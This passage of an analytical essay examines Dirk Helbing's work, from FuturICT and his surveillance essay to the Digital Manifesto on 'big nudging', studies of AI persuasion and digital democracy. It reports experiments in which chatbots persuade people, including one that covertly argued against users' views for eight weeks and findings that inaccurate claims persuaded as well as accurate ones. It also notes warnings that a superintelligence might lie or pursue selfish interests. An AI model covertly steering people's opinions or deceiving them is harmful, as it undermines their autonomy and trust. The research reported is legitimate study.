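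The contrast was somewhat exaggerated. Six months earlier, in IMDEA Networks' interview *We want to build a Planetary Nervous System* (2011), Helbing had described an open store to which scientists could contribute models. His introduction to the plan, *The FuturICT knowledge accelerator towards a more resilient and sustainable future* (2012), promised a decentralised platform under democratic control. But a single consortium would have built it, and Vespignani wanted to combine the competing models into one set of probabilities.

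### Privacy and the lost bid

The consortium promised not to track individuals. It would use data that people had agreed to share after learning what it was for, or data that nobody could easily trace to a person, as far as this was technically possible. It would delete sensitive records as soon as it had aggregated them, encrypt and decentralise its storage, and develop tools that gave people control over their own data. An ethics board would oversee all data collection. Without such protection, Helbing and his partners wrote in the FuturICT proposal, data collection of this kind could "enable total surveillance" and lead to "social sorting", in which some people never learn of options offered to others.

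Some of the protective technology did not exist yet, and the project was supposed to develop it. The consortium also advertised its tools to businesses as a way of "understanding their customers more deeply" and offering them more customised products, which is hard to reconcile with having no interest in individuals. The data could reveal a lot about individuals. Albert-László Barabási, an adviser to FuturICT, had built a model that used people's past movements to predict where they would be at 5 p.m. the next day, with 90% accuracy according to Weinberger.

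CORDIS's *Flagships of Science* records that the Commission chose projects on graphene and the human brain as the winners, which it announced on 28 January 2013. About a year later Helbing told Swissinfo that FuturICT had been "just a bit ahead of its time" and that the winners had longer track records. Bishop blamed himself for not explaining the project clearly enough, and recalled that the press had focused on the possible misuse of data. Both men belonged to the losing project, and it is unclear how much the doubts about prediction or privacy mattered to the judges. A smaller successor, FuturICT 2.0, received European funding from 2017 and worked on digital democracy and a new kind of financial system.

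### The essay against surveillance

On 12 July 2013, about five weeks after newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency, *Physics Today* published Helbing's essay *Qualified trust, not surveillance, is the basis of a stable society* (Helbing, 2013). Helbing discussed surveillance without mentioning Snowden. He wrote that since September 2001 each terrorist threat had served as a reason for more surveillance, and that Google and Facebook knew people better in some respects than their friends and families did. Yet governments, he wrote, had failed to control terrorism, the drug trade, cybercrime and tax evasion.

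He then asked whether a state that had all the data it wanted could create a safer order. The CIA's chief technology officer, Ira Hunt, had recently defended collecting everything by saying "you can't connect dots you don't have". Helbing replied that connecting the dots often fails. He argued that instability in a highly connected world comes mainly from feedback within the system, so an intervention that looks right can make matters worse. More data about individuals would not fix this, he said, and central control of such a system was "destined to fail". Surveillance would also do harm, he argued, because people who feel watched censor themselves and become less innovative.

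He also did not want to leave everything to self-interest, which had led to financial meltdowns and exhausted fish stocks. Instead, he wanted the parts of a system to regulate themselves by local rules, as his traffic lights do. Banks, for example, should have built-in breaking points, like the fuses in a house, so that one failure does not bring down the rest. Among people, trust would replace surveillance, with transparent reputation systems to show who deserves trust.

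The argument about feedback is the best part of the essay, because it explains why even a very well-informed authority could go wrong, but it does not show that surveillance is useless. Terrorism and tax evasion still exist, but there might be more of both without surveillance, and Helbing offered no comparison. Someone also has to set the local rules. A bank has little reason to install a fuse that protects its competitors, so a regulator would probably have to require it. Reputation systems record what people do and publish judgements on it. Helbing said they must be "transparent and properly designed", but in a short essay he did not explain how to stop them from becoming another form of surveillance.

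Helbing had already voiced doubts about surveillance and central control in his Edge talk a year before the essay, so the essay probably doesn't mark a sudden change of mind brought on by losing the billion euros and reading about Snowden. In the talk, he said that nobody could control complex information systems from the top down, and he rejected the view that society no longer needs privacy. He also asked how people change when they feel observed, and how recommender systems and personalised services would affect their decisions. That last question was behind his later warnings about "big nudging".

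Yet he was far more enthusiastic about the data in 2012. He called the information from Facebook, Twitter and Google searches a "huge opportunity" for business. He also saw great opportunities for science, and expected to find something like laws of human behaviour in such data. He treated privacy as a design problem and believed new technology could balance the interests of companies, governments and individuals. By July 2013 he was describing surveillance as an established fact and its spread as a threat to democracy. His principles had changed little, but he had become much less confident that the people who held the data would respect them.

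The timing doesn't fit either explanation well. Helbing published a blog post called "Google as God? Opportunities and Risks of the Information Age" in March 2013, after the lost bid but more than two months before the first Snowden reports. The proposal, which warned about total surveillance, was older than both events. In 2014 he wrote that he and his collaborators had raised the surveillance problem "early on", which is true, though they did so while asking for money to collect data on a global scale. Snowden's disclosures may have made him more alarmed, but he did not say so in the essay. He had not given up on FuturICT either. He was still coordinating it in July 2013, and he urged governments to put their surveillance money into "self-regulating global information systems", which comes close to describing his own project.

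## The Digital Manifesto and the case for digital democracy

In 2015 Helbing and eight co-authors published an appeal in the German popular science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. It was titled *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur* ("digital democracy instead of data dictatorship"; Helbing, Frey and colleagues, reprinted in 2017) but became known as the Digital Manifesto. *Scientific American*, the magazine's American sister publication, published an English version on 25 February 2017 as *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?*, and Helbing included it in *Towards Digital Enlightenment*, a book he edited in 2019.

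Helbing's co-authors came from several fields. Bruno Frey is an economist, Gerd Gigerenzer a psychologist who studies how people deal with risk, and Ernst Hafen a molecular biologist and former president of ETH Zurich. Michael Hagner works in science studies, Jeroen van den Hoven in the ethics of technology, Andrej Zwitter in international relations and Roberto Zicari in databases. Yvonne Hofstetter, a lawyer, ran a company that built AI control systems. All nine signed the main text, and most of them added short pieces under their own names, including one by Helbing on "big nudging".

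### Big nudging

Nudging means steering people's choices by changing how the options are presented, without forbidding any of them. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf is nudging its customers. Big nudging uses large amounts of personal data to tailor the nudge to each person. One customer might see a warning about heart disease and another a picture of an athlete, depending on what their searches revealed about them.

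Helbing and his co-authors argued that algorithms know what people think and feel, "possibly even better than our friends and family or even ourselves". A suggestion can fit a person so well that he believes the resulting decision is his own. It has to stay close to what he already believes to go unnoticed, so a large change of opinion takes many small steps. A government could sway undecided voters in its favour this way, and the manifesto concludes that whoever controls the technology can win elections.

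None of this comes from Helbing's research on crowds or traffic. The most concrete evidence is an experiment that Gigerenzer describes. During India's 2014 election, undecided voters looked up the three main candidates with a search engine, without knowing that the researchers had rearranged the results to favour one of them. Gigerenzer puts the gain from such manipulation at 20 percentage points among undecided voters. That is a large effect, but it required no personal data, because everyone in a group saw results slanted the same way. Outside the experiment, voters also hear from rival campaigns and from people they know.

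Defenders of nudging usually argue that someone has to arrange the options anyway, just as a canteen must put something at eye level, and that people remain free to choose. Helbing objected that nudging exploits psychological weaknesses instead of informing people. He accepted one example from Richard Thaler, the economist most closely associated with nudging. A satellite navigation system influences drivers, but they switch it on, enter the destination and pick one of the routes. Helbing would even allow big nudging if it had a solid scientific basis, ethical review and democratic control, and if the people concerned had the last word. This position is much milder than that of the main text, which calls "liberal paternalism" in principle a "totalitarian regime with a rosy cover".

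Part of the objection is fair whether or not steering works. University researchers need an ethics committee's approval and their subjects' informed consent even for harmless experiments on decision-making. Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had admitted to experimenting on their users, who had agreed only to the terms of use.

The AI researcher Tarek Besold attacked the manifesto in *Wider Vernunft und besseres Wissen?* (2017), a reply in the same volume as the German reprint. He called it alarmist rather than alarming and thought it harmed its own cause.

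The passage on China was overstated. Citing recent reports, Helbing and his co-authors wrote that every Chinese citizen would receive a "Citizen Score", which would affect loans, jobs and travel visas and would depend partly on what their friends did. In a separate box, they wrote less cautiously that all citizens were already rated on a single scale. Researchers who later studied China's social credit system found no such national score. They found a patchwork of blacklists and compliance records, many of them about companies, and pilot schemes in which some cities gave residents points. The blacklists could be harsh. People who ignored a court judgment, for example, could lose the right to buy plane and high-speed train tickets. But these bans punished a specific offence, whereas the manifesto described a continuous rating of a person's whole life. In 2020 Helbing still told the Wissenschaftskolleg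 that Chinese citizens gained and lost points for the videos they watched, the news they read and whether they cared for their parents.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

In 2015 nobody knew how well a machine could change people's minds. Researchers have since measured this, mostly with chatbots, which are much more capable than the recommendation systems Helbing had in mind.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points compared with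 a chat about something unpolitical, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

This may not confirm Helbing's fears, because the AI apparently won by giving people more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters needed about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters, who had been coached by then. Opinions shifted more when persuaders made more claims that could be checked, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

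The evidence for personal tailoring, which is what makes nudging "big", is weaker. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither messages customised to the individual nor a dialogue with the AI persuaded people much better than a single generic message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), however, reported that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message, depending on the model. That advantage is of little use to someone who wants to steer people without their noticing, because people have to agree to the conversation.

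The effects also fade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that 36% to 42% of the change remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is not necessarily reassuring, because a system that people use every day could repeat its message.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closest to testing what the manifesto describes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034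 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

A shift of one point could still decide a very close election. If a campaign won over 1% of its opponents in an evenly divided electorate, it would gain half a percentage point and change the margin by one point. But a vote is probably harder to change than an opinion on one economic policy, and rival campaigns would be trying the same thing. On the other hand, the chatbot could influence people only when its subject came up, while a search engine or news feed can control what people see, so the experiment doesn't rule out stronger effects from such systems.

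Outside such studies, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that AI persuasion is working, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Helbing and his co-authors had already argued that manipulation of an election would be hard to detect, which could explain the lack of evidence. They are right about the difficulty, but it also leaves them with no example to cite. So far, the evidence suggests that covert steering is much weaker than they feared, and that open argument by machines is more persuasive than almost anyone expected.

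Open argument by machines may not count as manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves that word for deception and describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Helbing made much the same distinction when he criticised nudging. But the participants in Hackenburg's experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, so the chance to inspect the reasons was of little use to them.

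### Why Helbing expects central control to fail

Suppose the steering worked perfectly. Helbing and his co-authors thought that a government would still be unable to run a society with it, because it could not work out where to steer. In the manifesto's figures, the amount of data doubles every 12 months and computing power every 18. The share of the data that computers can process after t years is then

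2^(t/1.5) / 2^t = 2^(−t/3)

of what it was at the start. It falls to half after three years and to a tenth after ten. The complexity of society grows faster still, they argued, because more and more things are connected to one another. Limits on data transfer add to the problem, since much local knowledge never reaches the centre.

The calculation is correct, but it proves little. A controller does not need all the data, and most of the growth may come from video, repeated sensor readings and similar data that would not help him. Helbing and his co-authors gave no doubling time for complexity and no way to measure it. They also carelessly predicted that within about ten years the amount of data would double every 12 hours. A year of growth at that rate is physically impossible, because the amount of data would increase by a factor of 2^730, a number with 220 digits.

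Human brains do not double in capacity, so citizens should fall behind even faster than computers. The best answer is that each citizen only has to understand his own surroundings and can act on what he knows without sending it anywhere. Friedrich Hayek had made a similar argument against central economic planning, and it does not depend on the growth curves.

This part of the case rests on Helbing's earlier work. The manifesto cites city traffic as proof that local control is often better than central control, and his self-controlled traffic lights are an example of local control. It then claims that this is true "even more so" of society. Gary King's earlier objection to FuturICT applies here too: citizens, unlike drivers, do not share a goal.

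Helbing turned this objection into an argument of his own. He and his co-authors wrote that nobody can say whether a society should maximise income, sustainability, happiness or life expectancy, and that people often learn only afterwards which would have been better. They argued that it is therefore safer to let people pursue many different goals, so that some of them are prepared for whatever happens. In the Wissenschaftskolleg interview he compared cities with companies, which maximise one quantity. He said that cities outlive companies even though having to balance many interests makes them less efficient by any single measure.

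This is a good argument against a machine that maximises a single number for everyone, but it also weakens the comparison with traffic. Engineers can tell that the traffic lights work by measuring waiting times, which everyone wants to reduce. Without an agreed measure, nobody can show in the same way that a decentralised society performs better. Most governments also set limits, on pollution or bank debt for instance, and leave people free within them, rather than maximising anything. The argument does not address this kind of central control.

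The manifesto's examples of failed steering are weak as well. In 2009, German authorities encouraged everyone to get vaccinated against swine flu, and some recipients developed narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. But that campaign was open, and judging it would require counting the infections it prevented. Helbing and his co-authors also suggested that fitness bracelets might reduce heart disease but lead to more hip operations, though they gave no figures. They concluded that in a complex system an improvement in one area "almost inevitably" makes another worse. Lucerne's new traffic lights are a small counterexample, as they cut average waiting times for pedestrians, buses and cars.

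### Independent judgement

The manifesto's last argument against steering is that it would damage collective intelligence, the ability of a diverse group to reach better answers together than its members would alone. Helbing and his co-authors wrote that this works only if people search for information and make decisions independently. Helbing could support this with the wisdom-of-crowds experiment in Zurich, in which students who saw one another's guesses came to agree without becoming more accurate.

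Steering by a central authority is different, though, and possibly worse. A shared push can worsen a group's judgement even if it leaves people's differences intact. Say the true answer is 10 and two people guess 4 and 14, so that their average of 9 is nearly right. If someone nudges both guesses up by 3, to 7 and 17, they are as diverse as before, but their average is 12, twice as far from the truth. The Zurich experiment did not test this, because nobody was trying to push the students in a chosen direction.

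Helbing and his co-authors also claimed that personalised information brings people's actions into line, and that it splits society into hostile groups that no longer understand each other. These claims are hard to reconcile. Both could be true if each group became more uniform while the groups drifted apart, but the result would look more like a civil conflict than the obedient population of a "data dictatorship".

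### Superintelligence and digital twins

Helbing and his co-authors expected computers to surpass people in almost all areas between 2020 and 2060. They took seriously the warnings of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human. They wrote that such a machine could make mistakes, lie, pursue selfish interests or fall under someone's influence. They described people handing over control by following the machine's instructions, not a machine seizing power.

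They also argued that such a machine could not match the collective intelligence of a whole population, because replacing everyone's thinking with one computer cluster would reduce the diversity of solutions. This argument holds only if there is one machine, or many that think alike. Many different AI systems could be diverse too, and the manifesto's own vision of the future includes networks that combine human and artificial intelligence.

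Helbing mainly fears the people and institutions that use AI. The manifesto warns of a "Feudalism 2.0" in which a few decision-makers control the algorithms. In 2020 he described a struggle between states and companies over who would run the societies of the future, and thought the winner might be the Chinese system, a "Google-cracy" or a digital democracy. A Deutsche Telekom page quotes him as warning that big nudging, citizen scores and implants "could lead to digitally enabled slavery".

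The mention of implants belongs to his later, more speculative warnings about "digital twins", which are computer models of real things that continuously receive data from them. Engineers use them for machines and factories. In *Digital Twins*, Helbing and Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo (2022) acknowledged countless useful applications in health, production and climate policy. They also thought it conceivable that someone might build one of the whole planet, use it to maximise "planetary health", and change human behaviour as its owners wished.

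Helbing took this further in a TEDx talk in Geneva, *Who is Messing with Your Digital Twin?*, which Complexity Digest listed in May 2022. He suggested that nanotechnology, AI and quantum technology could together bring a new level of surveillance. TED attached a note to the talk, describing it as "the speaker's personal views and interpretation of technology and surveillance". TED did not call anything in the talk false or identify the claims that had prompted the note. A likely guess is the forecast about nanotechnology, because it goes well beyond what phones and search engines can do.

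### Digital democracy

Helbing's alternative to central control is digital democracy, in which digital tools help citizens deliberate, vote and design solutions. The manifesto ends with ten principles, including decentralised information systems, filters that users can adjust, and better education about technology. Companies would have to send people a copy of the data collected about them, which people would keep in a personal store and release as they chose. Hafen proposed cooperative data banks owned by citizens. Frey wanted online debates followed by referendums, and an official devil's advocate in every public body.

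Helbing later added a "City Olympics", in which cities would compete to find the best ways to save energy, for example, then publish their solutions for others to copy and combine. In *Digital Democracies Will Be Able to Combine the Best of All Systems* (Velev, 2020), an interview with the Bulgarian news agency BTA, Helbing said he hoped to unite competition, which he associated with capitalism, with the collective intelligence of democracies and the help of AI.

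Online debate is hard to reconcile with the demand for independent judgement, because its purpose is for people to influence one another. People can do both if they form a view alone before discussing it, but someone has to design the platform to ensure that order.

The Swiss city of Aarau has tried participatory budgeting, a part of digital democracy in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend some of the city's money. Aarau used a voting rule called the method of equal shares. In a town with 100 voters and 10,000 francs, 60 voters in the east might want two projects that cost 5,000 francs each, while 40 in the west want one that costs 4,000. If the projects with the most votes win, the east's two projects take the whole budget. Under equal shares, each voter controls 100 francs. The easterners have 6,000 francs between them, enough for one of their projects, and the westerners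 can pay for theirs.

Evangelos Pournaras, who wrote the article "Build Digital Democracy" with Helbing in 2015, discusses Aarau in a chapter of the 2026 handbook on democracy and AI. According to the introduction by Pournaras and colleagues, he reports that fairer voting methods produce more winning projects, spread them more evenly across a city, represent more voters, and have a greater effect on welfare, education and culture. The first three results follow largely from the voting rule itself, as the example shows. The improvement is real, but it comes from a better way of counting votes and would work with paper ballots. A rule for dividing money is also little help with yes-or-no questions, such as whether to build a motorway.

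In the introduction to the handbook, Helbing and his co-authors repeat the manifesto's arguments about data, complexity and the lack of an agreed goal. They add limits from mathematics and physics, such as chaos and problems that no computer can solve. These limits also apply to parliaments, so they are a better argument for modest forecasts than for decentralisation.

The attitude to AI has changed, however. The 2015 manifesto presented AI mostly as a threat and digital assistants as a hope for later. In 2026 Helbing and his co-authors say it is too simplistic to ask whether AI is good or bad for democracy, and ask instead how citizens should use it "and on whose terms". In his own chapter, Helbing proposes repairing safeguards such as the rule of law, reviving public debate, and upgrading democracy with new voting methods and large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Other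 contributors want such models to check facts, summarise opinions or help people with little education put their experience into words.

All of this would put language models in the middle of public debate, and only a few companies can build the best ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these companies could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. A company whose model summarised a citizens' debate would have a similar opportunity, unless the citizens could check the summary or choose a different model.
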